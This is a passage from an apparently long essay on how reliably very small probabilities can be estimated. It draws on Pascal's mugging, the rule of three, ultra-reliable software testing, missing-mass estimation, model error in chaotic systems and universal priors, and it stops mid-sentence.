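Knowing how a system works can make it possible to estimate a probability even when no search could find an example of the event. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a scrambled string of 256 bits, and finding an input that gives a particular hash is computationally infeasible. Importance sampling would therefore find none and estimate the probability as zero. But because the scrambling looks random, the probability of any one hash is easy to estimate as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

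This estimate is sensible, but it still contains computing error. Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 random bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs and 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so almost certainly no input produces a hash that someone has named in advance, and the true probability is zero. If some input does produce it, the true probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is about 10⁴⁷ times the estimate. The definition of the hash function already settles which case holds, and a reasoner with unlimited computation would check every input and replace 2⁻²⁵⁶ with the true probability.

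### Uncertainty about what one's own assumptions imply

Amy was in the same position when she was 50% confident that her package had arrived, but a short calculation would have settled the question. Yudkowsky describes a harder case. Someone asks a mathematician who accepts certain axioms how probable a theorem X is. X follows from the axioms, but the mathematician can't see how and answers 50%. Then someone points out a lemma Y, which looks likely given the axioms and from which X obviously follows. The mathematician now thinks it 90% probable that X and Y are both true. X must be at least as probable as X and Y together, so the mathematician has to raise the probability of X too, to perhaps 91%.

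The mathematician has made no new observation. A long enough search through the consequences of the axioms would have found the lemma, so the jump from 50% to 91% corrected a computing error. Unlike with a simulation, the mathematician had no way of knowing the size of the error beforehand, because there is no formula like 1/√(Np) for a proof that nobody has found.

Ordinary probability theory is little help here because it assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every logical consequence of their beliefs. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Everything provable follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a weaker standard that a limited reasoner can meet. They treat each mathematical statement as a share that pays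 $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's credences as the share prices. The reasoner sets new prices every day while a mechanical process slowly produces proofs. Roughly, the standard requires that no trader who risks a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits with a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time).

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this standard, and proved a good deal about any reasoner that does:

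- The price of every statement eventually settles down. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) sketches the reason: if a price kept swinging between high and low, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever.
- The prices it settles on are consistent. Theorems end up at $1, contradictions at nothing, and no statement is priced above its own consequences.
- The reasoner learns patterns well before it can check individual cases. If late digits of π are hard to predict, it comes to price "the nth digit is a 7" at about 10 cents when n is large.

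All of this concerns the long run. The standard rules out only unlimited profits, and a trader can make only a limited profit from a finite period of bad prices, so a reasoner could set absurd prices for the first million days and still meet the standard. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that consistency in the limit is a weak requirement. It allows a reasoner to be 100% sure that a program will output 0, and also 100% sure that it will output 1, until the program finishes. Their algorithm has stronger properties that work against such errors, but these hold only asymptotically, with poor bounds on how long they take to appear. The researchers call the algorithm "ultimately impractical".

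If such a reasoner assigns a statement a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ today, that probability may later fall toward zero, or rise toward 1 if a proof is found. The theorems don't limit how long it can take to come within a factor of ten of its final value. A person who suspects that a tiny credence rests on unfinished reasoning therefore knows that more thought could change it, but not by how much, or how much thought it would take.

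### Whether scarce computation favours ignoring rare events

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, argue that considering the likely outcomes and ignoring the rest is bad advice for someone short of time. They treat deliberation as a kind of simulation, in which a person imagines one possible outcome after another and averages how good or bad they are. Imagining each outcome takes time, so the person can consider only a few. Simple simulation fits the advice they reject, because most of the outcomes in a small sample are likely ones.

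In one of their examples, a choice like riding a motorcycle without a helmet has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth −10⁹, and every other outcome is worth between −1 and 1. The expected value is about −1,000, so the rider should wear one. But a rider who imagines outcomes in proportion to their real probabilities would have to imagine almost 700,000 of them to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster. With any realistic number, the rider will almost always go without the helmet.

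The best way to use a few samples is again importance sampling. Lieder and colleagues show that the estimate varies least when a person imagines each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by its distance from the expected value. For the disaster, this product is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁹, or 1,000. For all the other outcomes together, it is also about 1,000 (1 × 1,000), so the rider should use half of the samples on the disaster and give it a correspondingly tiny weight in the average. Ten such samples will miss the disaster only once in 1,024 attempts. Even if the disaster appears just once in the ten, the estimate is about −111, which is low enough for the rider to put on the helmet.

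Lieder and colleagues think the human mind does something similar, and that this is why people remember extreme events so easily and overestimate how often they happen. With few samples, a method like this gives biased estimates, but they argue that the bias is worth accepting because the estimates vary so much less. Whether or not they are right about the mind, the mathematics undermines the claim that scarce computation justifies ignoring rare events. Scarce computation is a reason to skip an outcome only when its probability *multiplied by its stakes* is small.

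This is a problem for Pascal, because by his own figures the mugger's offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation and his wallet is worth 1. If he has time for only a few thoughts, he should devote most of them to the mugger. He should also devote some to rival hypotheses with similar stakes, and more computation would let him think of more of them.

But to apply the ideal rule, a person must already know the probabilities and the expected value. In Lieder and colleagues' model, memory supplies rough estimates of both. Every experience leaves a trace, which is stronger if the experience was extreme, and common events leave more traces than rare ones. A motorcyclist can draw on a lifetime of rides and reports of crashes. Pascal has no memories of Operators of the Seventh Dimension, so his 10⁻¹⁶ is a guess. If it is a hundred times too high, his estimate of the offer's value will be too, no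 matter how many outcomes he imagines or how cleverly he chooses them.

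## Checking how small a probability the data can support

Suppose Pascal has met 10,000 strangers, and none of them was an Operator of the Seventh Dimension. If he treats each meeting as an independent trial with the same small chance p of producing an Operator, he can work out how small p must be for his experience to be unsurprising. He doesn't need a computer for this, and more computation would not give him more observations.

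### The rule of three

The chance of meeting no Operators in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The larger p is, the more surprising it would be to have met none. The usual cutoff is the value of p that leaves only a 5% chance of such a record:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

If an event hasn't happened in n trials, 3/n is an upper 95% bound on its probability. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when some were claiming to have had no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can be 95% confident that the death rate is below 1%. But if the true rate were 1 in 200, more than a fifth of surgeons would still have had no deaths after 300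 operations.

Pascal's 10,000 strangers give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴. His credence that the mugger has magical powers is 10⁻¹⁵, which is 300 billion times lower. To support that credence by counting alone, he would need to meet 3 × 10¹⁵ strangers, tens of thousands of times as many people as have ever lived. If 10⁻¹⁵ is reasonable, almost all of the support for it must come from other evidence, such as what he knows about the laws of nature.

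#### Why the bound is not an estimate

The rule gives the highest probability that is reasonably consistent with the data, which may be far above the most reasonable estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a contrast agent that radiologists have used for years, with serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. A hospital that compared those two numbers would reject the new agent, although nothing in the data suggests that it is worse. (*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about comparing a bound with an estimate in this way, and adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism.) Using the observed frequency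 of zero instead would favour the new agent on equally weak evidence, because even the old agent would produce no reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time.

Winkler and colleagues recommend starting with a prior and updating it on the 167 patients. One common prior that is supposed to be neutral reproduces the 1.8% bound, but others give bounds as close to zero as one likes. Winkler and colleagues therefore suggest a prior based on what doctors already know. If the doctors expected a risk of about 0.15%, like the old agent's, and were 95% sure that it was below 0.75%, their estimate after the trial should be 0.022%, with an upper bound of 0.11%. This bound is 16 times lower than the one the rule of three gives for the same patients, and the difference comes entirely from the prior.

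A high estimate isn't always the cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder she tested positive for affects about 1 baby in 250,000, so the probability that she had it depended heavily on the test's false-positive rate, and nobody had yet seen a false positive.

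| Figure for the false-positive rate | Rate | Probability that Casey has the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 100% |
| Rule of three | 0.00023 | about 2% |
| Estimate using a prior based on expert advice | 0.00007 | about 5% |

Using the highest plausible rate of false alarms makes the disease look less likely, which is hardly cautious for the parents. Pascal would face a similar problem if he tried to be careful by using an upper bound on the probability, because it would raise the value of the mugger's offer and make him more likely to hand over his wallet.

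### Relative error in observed frequencies

When an event does happen occasionally, its frequency in the data gives an estimate above zero, but the estimate may still be poor. For an event of probability p in T observations, the relative error is 1/√(pT), as with simulated runs. Multiplying by p gives the absolute error, √(p/T). For 10,000 observations:

| True probability | Expected count | Absolute error | Relative error |
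|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 3% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0003 | 32% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.00003 | 316% |

As events get rarer, the absolute error in their estimated probabilities shrinks, but the relative error grows. An expected-value calculation multiplies the absolute error by the prize, so an error of 0.00003 changes the result by less than a cent if the prize is $100, but by $300,000 if the prize is $10 billion.

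In *What are we weighting for?*, Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020) use this pattern to defend people's tendency in experiments to behave as if rare events were more probable than the experimenter has told them. Psychologists usually treat this tendency as a mistake. Peters and colleagues point out that the experimenter knows the odds, whereas people outside a laboratory generally have to estimate them from a limited record. An event with a true probability of 0.1% will almost always occur either once or not at all in 100 observations, so someone who relies on the observed frequency will conclude either that it is impossible or that it is ten times more common than it is. An event with a probability of 50% will almost always occur between 35 and 65 times, a much smaller relative error.

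They suggest that a person who dislikes surprises should add the standard error to each estimated probability, then scale the results to add up to 1. Before scaling, an event seen once in 100 observations doubles from 1% to 2%, because its standard error is also 1%, while an event seen 50 times rises from 50% to about 57%. Rare events gain proportionally more, as they do in the experiments. The adjustment shrinks as the data accumulate. If the 1% event has occurred 10,000 times in a million observations, its standard error is only 0.01%.

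This explains why someone might sensibly give rare events extra weight, but it doesn't show that their probabilities are higher than the data suggest. The frequency is already correct on average, so adding a standard error makes it too high on average. It is a reasonable precaution against disasters, but it would also lead people to overpay for lottery tickets. And the formula adds nothing when an event has never happened, because the standard error it gives for a count of zero is zero. (In their simulations, Peters and colleagues measured the error across 1,000 parallel records, but Pascal has only one.)

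### Testing software for extreme reliability

Engineers have to plan for failures that have never happened and must remain extremely rare. Civil aviation, for example, commonly requires a critical system to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this requirement is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

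By the rule of three, testers would need 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to be 95% confident that a system meets this standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target ten times stricter, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate.

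Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar figure using Bayesian analysis. Starting from a prior meant to represent ignorance, they find that a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running another t hours without failing. Testers who want an even chance of 10⁹ more hours without failure therefore need to see 10⁹ hours without failure first, which would take about 114,000 years.

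A more optimistic prior shortens the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one example, the testers have 1,000 hours of perfect operation and want to conclude that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. They can reach that conclusion if their prior already gave it a 46% chance, in which case the test has added only four percentage points.

#### Attempts to get by with less testing

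One alternative is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the drop in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with the records of six programs. The first program initially failed on 98% of inputs, and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after six bugs were fixed. If the trend continued, its programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

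One way to make software more reliable is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But the failures may not be independent, because programmers may make similar mistakes and some inputs are harder than others. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independent failures would produce.

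A tester could easily miss this. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. In a century of testing, the tester would probably never see a joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence would estimate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, more than 300 times too low.

A company's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all of its first n projects, and nobody knew beforehand how good it was, the probability that it will succeed on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1-in-12 chance of falling short.

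#### What faster computers changed

Littlewood and Strigini blame these difficulties on a "paucity of evidence" that better mathematics cannot fix. For software, though, computation could supply some of the missing evidence. A program's response to a given input follows from its code, so an unlimited computer could test every possible input. Not knowing those responses is therefore computing error, in the terms used earlier.

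In their 2011 article *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Engineers then have to worry about problems such as faulty test equipment and an unreliable procedure for marking answers right or wrong. They also need to know how often real flights will produce the inputs that make the program fail, and they can't learn this from the code. In 2011 the designers of a proposed British nuclear reactor needed a protection system with at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing when called on, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for a similar system 20 years before. Littlewood and Strigini thought the requirements had grown faster than anyone's ability to show that a system meets them.

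### The chance of something never yet seen

The rule of three applies to an event named in advance. A naturalist collecting moths may instead want to know how likely the next moth is to belong to any species not yet in the collection. Statisticians call the combined probability of everything absent from a sample the "missing mass". Its observed frequency is zero by definition, so the naturalist needs another method to estimate it.

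The standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, is named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. It divides the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of moths caught. If the naturalist has caught 1,000 moths and 30 species appear only once, the estimate is 3%.

To see why this works, imagine setting aside one of the moths and asking whether its species appears among the other 999. The answer is no for exactly 30 of the 1,000 moths, so 3% of them would have been new if they had come last. The algebra gives the same result. A species with probability p appears exactly once in n catches with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and adding up all the species gives

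Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

which is also the probability that, after n − 1 catches, the next moth belongs to a new species. The estimate is therefore correct on average, apart from the difference of one moth.

#### Why no method works for every distribution

The Good–Turing estimate is usually close in absolute terms, but its relative error can be large when the missing mass is small. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can guarantee a given relative accuracy for every possible distribution, however large the sample.

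The proof uses a family of distributions that can be pictured as populations of moths. One species makes up half of all moths. The other species come in pairs. The first pair makes up a quarter of all moths, the second an eighth, and so on. Within each pair, one species is three times as common as the other, but the naturalist doesn't know which.

Suppose the naturalist has caught both species in every pair before a certain one, one species from that pair, and none from the later pairs. Let s be that pair's share of all moths. The later pairs also make up s in total, since s/2 + s/4 + s/8 + ... = s. The uncaught species in the pair makes up either a quarter or three quarters of s, so the missing mass is either 1.25s or 1.75s. The same catch could occur in both cases, so any estimate the naturalist gives will be off by at least a sixth of the true value in one of them.

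More moths would settle the question for this pair, but the same problem then arises with a rarer one. Mossel and Ohannessian show that it recurs at sample sizes of 13, 26, 52 and so on without end, each time with a probability of at least 1 in 5,000. No method becomes fully reliable on every distribution in the family.

More computation doesn't change this result, because the proof covers every possible rule for turning a sample into an estimate, including rules too complex for any computer to run. Anyone who promises a fixed relative accuracy must therefore be assuming something about the distribution. But the failures that the theorem guarantees are modest and rare, and Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the largest ones, so the theorem doesn't show that estimates of unseen events are usually bad.

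#### Assumptions that help

Several assumptions would be enough. The Good–Turing estimate becomes accurate in relative terms if the expected number of species caught exactly once grows without limit as the catch grows. This happens when there are many rare species, just as a language has many rare words. If instead the probabilities fall by a constant ratio from one species to the next, the naturalist can estimate the ratio from common species and extrapolate to the rest.

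A limit on the number of species also helps, but only by putting an upper bound on the missing mass. A single species contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass, and this contribution is at most 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. With 100 species and 10,000 moths, the expected missing mass is therefore at most 0.37%. For a finite number of species, *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) gives an upper bound that holds with high probability, not just on average.

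The dam engineers have the same problem when they ask how likely the next flood is to exceed every flood on record. Mossel and Ohannessian extend their proof to this case. To estimate that probability reliably, the engineers have to assume a regular shape for the distribution of floods, and records of ordinary floods can't fully test that assumption for extreme ones.

### When ignoring data improves an estimate

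When data are scarce, a method that ignores some of them can be more accurate than one that uses them all. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that this can happen even when gathering and processing information takes no time or effort. If so, saving time and effort is not the only reason to use simple rules.

They illustrate the point with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of varying complexity to random samples of 30 days, then used each curve to predict the other days. More complex curves matched the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, predicted the other days best. The more complex curves predicted worse because they fitted chance variation in the sample as well as the seasonal pattern.

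The explanation is that a method's expected squared error has three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and the method's average answer over all the samples it might have received. Variance measures how much the answer changes from one sample to another. Noise is unpredictable variation in the thing being predicted, and it affects every method. A simple curve may be biased because it has the wrong shape, but it changes little between samples. A flexible curve can have no bias and still do worse because its variance is so high. In a second test, Gigerenzer and Brighton generated temperatures from a curve of degree 3. Curves of degree 2 made better predictions than curves of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curves could match the true one.

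The same thing can happen with much cruder rules. "Take-the-best" is a rule for guessing which of two things is larger, such as the populations of two cities. It checks clues one at a time, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. It starts with the clue that has been most reliable in the past and stops at the first that favors one city. In 20 studies, it made better predictions on average than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for regression.

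Simple rules do not always win. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed one artificial environment in which take-the-best had no bias and still did worse than a more elaborate version of itself. Which method is better depends on the environment and the size of the sample. (*Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes their evidence that most people actually rely on such rules, but that is a question about psychology and doesn't affect the mathematics.)

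Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument does not show that extra computation is itself harmful. The complex curves did badly because 30 days of data was too little to determine their shape. A reasoner with unlimited computation could also fit the simple curve, and would choose it if it seemed likely to predict better. But that choice requires some idea of which patterns are likely, which Gigerenzer and Brighton describe as making a bet.

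#### When zero is more accurate than the frequency

The same reasoning applies to a rare event. Suppose the event has probability p and a reasoner has n independent observations. The observed frequency is correct on average, so it has no bias, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. An estimate of zero has no variance, because it ignores the data, but it has a bias of p. Zero therefore has the lower expected squared error when

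p² < p(1 − p)/n

Dividing by p and multiplying by n gives np < 1 − p, or np below about 1 when p is small. So zero is the more accurate estimate when the expected number of occurrences is below about one, even if everyone knows the event is possible.

This is hard to use as a rule, because whether np is below 1 depends on p, which the reasoner is trying to find out. It also doesn't help with Pascal's 10,000 strangers. None of them was an Operator, so the observed frequency is already zero and the two estimates are the same.

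#### Testing the two estimates on a decision

Suppose p is one in a million, n is 100,000, and the event would bring a payoff of 10 million. The reasoner would expect to see the event 0.1 times, so zero should be a more accurate estimate of p than the observed frequency. Zero's squared error is 10⁻¹², and the expected squared error of the frequency is about ten times as large.

Now suppose someone offers the reasoner a single chance at the payoff. The true expected value is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁷, or 10, so the reasoner should accept at a cost of 1 and refuse at a cost of 50.

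A reasoner who estimates the probability as zero will always refuse. One who uses the frequency will refuse if the event is absent from the record, which has probability e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. In the other 9.5% of cases, the event has occurred at least once, so the frequency is at least 1 in 100,000, the offer seems worth at least 100, and the reasoner will accept at either cost. The average gain is 0.095 × (10 − 1), or 0.86, at a cost of 1, and 0.095 × (10 − 50), or −3.8, at a cost of 50.

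The table also includes a reasoner who uses the upper 95% bound and always accepts the offer. With no events on record, the rule of three gives a probability of 3 in 100,000 and a value of 300 for the offer, and any events would raise both figures.

| Estimate used | Expected squared error | Average gain at a cost of 1 | Average gain at a cost of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10⁻¹² | 0 | 0 |
| Observed frequency | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.86 | −3.8 |
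| Upper 95% bound | about 10⁻⁹ | 9 | −40 |
| True probability | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The most accurate of the three estimates leads to the best decisions when the cost is 50, but the order reverses when the cost is 1. The upper bound then does as well as the true probability, even though its squared error is about a thousand times that of an estimate of zero.

Squared error measures how far an estimate is from the truth, but the decision depends only on whether the estimate is above or below the break-even probability, which is the cost divided by the payoff. The break-even probability is 10⁻⁷ at a cost of 1 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ at a cost of 50, and the true probability, 10⁻⁶, lies between them. An estimate of zero is below both, so it leads to the wrong decision at a cost of 1 and the right one at a cost of 50. The reasoner therefore can't decide whether to use zero from its accuracy alone, without considering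 the cost and the payoff.

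## Allowing for wrong models and unforeseen possibilities

In the dam example, most of the error came from doubt about whether the model described extreme floods correctly, and faster computers barely reduced it. *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) isolates this kind of error in a thought experiment with unlimited computation.

### The demon's apprentices

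Frigg and colleagues give Laplace's all-knowing demon two apprentices who share its unlimited computing power. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations but can only measure the present approximately. The Freshman Apprentice has the same imperfect measurements, and his equations are slightly wrong.

They are forecasting the number of fish in a pond, as a fraction r of the most the pond could hold. The Freshman thinks that each week's population determines the next by the rule

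next r = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule is

next r = (1 − ε) × 4r(1 − r) + (16ε/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³), with ε = 0.1

The true rule looks much more complicated, but it simplifies to f − 0.02f(1 − f), where f is the Freshman's answer for next week. The correction is at most 0.005, when f is 0.5.

The error grows because the Freshman's rule is chaotic. On average it doubles small differences every week, and seven doublings would turn 0.005 into 0.64. Here is what happens to a pond that starts at exactly 0.2:

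| Week | Freshman's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

The apprentices don't know the starting population exactly, so they take 1,024 values that fit the measurements and work out where each one leads. The Senior Apprentice's forecasts spread out, but the true population turns up where she thought it was likely to be. The Freshman's probabilities match hers fairly well after two weeks and after four. After eight weeks they hardly overlap with hers, and he is confident of outcomes that will not happen. Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise from 2,048 random starting points. His eight-week probabilities were close to hers only about a quarter of the time, and almost half the time they were about as misleading as in the first case.

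The four-week forecasts look safe, so the Freshman opens a casino and takes bets on the fish at the odds those forecasts imply. Nine gamblers who know nothing about fish each bet a tenth of their money every round. One bets only on outcomes that the Freshman considers more than 50% likely, the next on outcomes between 25% and 50%, and so on down. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times their starting money. Frigg and colleagues then gave 2,048 such casinos £1 million each. Most went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted more than 40. The heavy losses came from outcomes that the Freshman considered very unlikely but were common.

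#### How far the example generalizes

Frigg and colleagues argue that if a nonlinear model's equations are even slightly wrong, no one should rely on its probabilities for decisions unless they can show that the model is "structurally stable". Roughly, this means that a small change in the equations changes the system's behaviour only a little. Mathematicians have proved that some systems are not structurally stable and cannot even be approximated by ones that are. Frigg and colleagues call the danger from small errors in a model's equations the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. They apply their argument to climate models, among others.

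Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) reply in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* that this is an argument by analogy, and that many climate models differ from the pond in ways that weaken the analogy. They consider most of the claims overstated, and make a similar case in *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016).

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, criticise the mathematics. A system is structurally unstable if, however small a limit one sets on changes to it, at least one change within that limit alters its behaviour in kind. Every other change might be harmless, and even the harmful one might produce only a tiny error. The solar system, for example, is structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict it very well. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg add that the standard definition applies only to rules that can be run backwards, which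 excludes the Freshman's rule. Under that rule, populations of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84, so nobody can work out last week's population from this week's.

They also object to calling two rules similar because their answers differ by at most 0.005 after one week. Nabergall and colleagues prove that a small enough amount of any bounded rule can be mixed into the Freshman's rule without exceeding that limit. So it is unsurprising that some "similar" rule gives very different results after eight weeks, and this doesn't show that the mistakes scientists actually make are like this one.

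Still, they accept that errors in a model sometimes matter more than anything else. For example, seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York, the European weather model predicted its landfall accurately, while the American one predicted that the storm would head out to sea. They conclude that researchers must examine each case separately. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, observes that both sides think model error can be a serious problem and disagree mainly about how widespread it is. Lam also argues that a change in the kind of behaviour can make a forecast useless even if the mathematics doesn't determine how large the error will be. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms and maintain that model error can limit forecasts in principle.

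The critics seem right that the general claim doesn't follow. Frigg and colleagues themselves say they know of no rigorous proof that the probabilities will diverge. But one example is enough to show that unlimited computation doesn't make a probability reliable, and nobody disputes that the Freshman's forecasts fail. Unlike Pascal, he can check his forecasts by counting the fish every week, and going bankrupt a few times should also make him doubt them.

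### Considering every model at once

With unlimited computation, the Freshman could assign a probability to every possible model instead of relying on one equation, then combine the models' forecasts and update the probabilities as the counts come in. Frigg and colleagues object that "all models" is not a well-defined collection, that there is no obvious way to spread probability over it, and that it might not contain the truth.

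The mathematician Ray Solomonoff's work of the 1960s offers a partial answer, which is to consider every model that a computer program can express. In a universal prior, a hypothesis whose shortest program is n bits long gets a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra bit halves the probability, which acts as a complexity penalty. The true rule for the fish can be written as a short program, so a reasoner with this prior would consider it from the start and favour it after enough weekly counts. The prior describes an ideal reasoner, because no real computer could do the whole calculation, even with unlimited time. Some programs run for ever, and no general method can identify them all.

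But the length of a program depends on the computer, or the programming language, that it is written for. If a translator of c bits lets each computer run the other's programs, the shortest programs for any hypothesis differ by at most c bits, and the two priors differ by at most a factor of 2ᶜ. Mathematicians often treat this constant as unimportant. It is not unimportant when the probability is tiny:

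| Length of translator | Largest possible factor | Possible range if one computer gives 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹³ |
| 30 bits | about a billion | 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 50 bits | about 10¹⁵ | 10⁻³¹ to 0.1 |

Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, and translators between real programming languages are much longer. These factors are only upper limits, and two computers might assign similar probabilities to the mugger's claim. But the theory doesn't guarantee this or determine which computer to use. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe Markus Müller's failed attempt to find a natural choice by looking at how easily computers can simulate one another. Requiring a short translator to some standard computer doesn't solve the problem, because we would still have to choose the standard.

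Two ideal reasoners could each work out their own prior perfectly and still disagree by a factor of a billion. If the evidence supports only one answer, at least one of them has made an error that unlimited computation wouldn't fix. A strict subjectivist would say that neither has made an error.

#### When evidence corrects the prior

Evidence often makes the choice of prior unimportant. Suppose one reasoner starts with even odds on a hypothesis and another with odds of about one to a billion (2⁻³⁰). They then make 60 independent observations, each twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Their odds rise to about 10¹⁸ to 1 and 10⁹ to 1, so both are now practically certain that the hypothesis is true.

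They still disagree about the chance that it is *false*, which the first reasoner puts at about 10⁻¹⁸ and the second at about 10⁻⁹. Each observation multiplied both reasoners' odds by the same amount, so the factor of a billion between them never shrank. This is harmless for most purposes, but if someone offers a vast prize payable only if the hypothesis is false, the second reasoner will value the offer a billion times more highly than the first.

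Similarly, when we use a universal prior to predict the bits a program generates, the number of mistakes has a limit that depends on the program's length, and changing the computer adds only a constant to that limit. A few dozen extra mistakes may not matter over a long sequence, but even one is too many for someone who has to make a single decision.

Evidence helps less when a reasoner's observations depend on its actions. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent that combines a universal prior with the rule of maximizing expected reward. They choose a routine, which could even be doing nothing, and imagine a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows it. If the agent ever departs from the routine, it never gets any reward again. They build a universal prior that favours this world over the agent's ordinary expectations by, say, 1,000 to 1. If the best possible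 reward is 1, the agent will stick to the routine whenever it expects more than 0.001 from it, even if something else would have earned nearly 1.

The agent will never discover its mistake, because while it follows the routine, the threatening world and the normal one would produce the same observations. The likelihood ratio is therefore always 1, and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1. A computer rigged in this way can still run the ordinary computer's programs with at most 10 extra bits, although running its programs on the ordinary computer may take many more.

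Forcing the agent to experiment would help, but Leike and Hutter point out that it would then have to try actions that it expects to have very bad or dangerous results. Pascal is in a similar position. He is deciding whether to hand over his wallet, and he can only find out whether this mugger would pay by doing so.

### Possibilities that nobody has listed

A person can't list every program, and will often leave out something important. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this is a serious problem for anyone trying to do the most good for everyone. We can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, so we can't assign them values and probabilities and add them up. DiGiovanni replaces the usual sum with an "unawareness-inclusive expected value", which is meant to cover outcomes the chooser hasn't thought of, and concludes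 that impartial altruists should suspend judgment.

Someone who doesn't know whether the unforeseen good outcomes or the unforeseen bad ones are larger has no grounds for assuming that they cancel out. But a person may sometimes have evidence about which are larger. If the considerations that a planner overlooked in the past nearly always made projects look worse, the planner can reasonably expect the ones overlooked next time to do the same.

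Thinking of a new possibility can also change the relative probabilities of the old ones. The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that rationality does not generally require reducing all the old probabilities in the same proportion to make room for the new one. Suppose Pascal takes the mugger's strange offer as slight evidence of magical powers, because ordinary thieves don't talk like that. Then it occurs to him that the mugger may be a philosopher testing an argument. The offer is now less surprising from someone without powers, so Pascal should think magical powers less likely relative to the other explanations.

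#### What more thinking could uncover

The *Resource guide* on this subject lists, among the questions it covers, how unawareness differs from simply needing to think more before acting. Part of the answer depends on why the possibility is missing:

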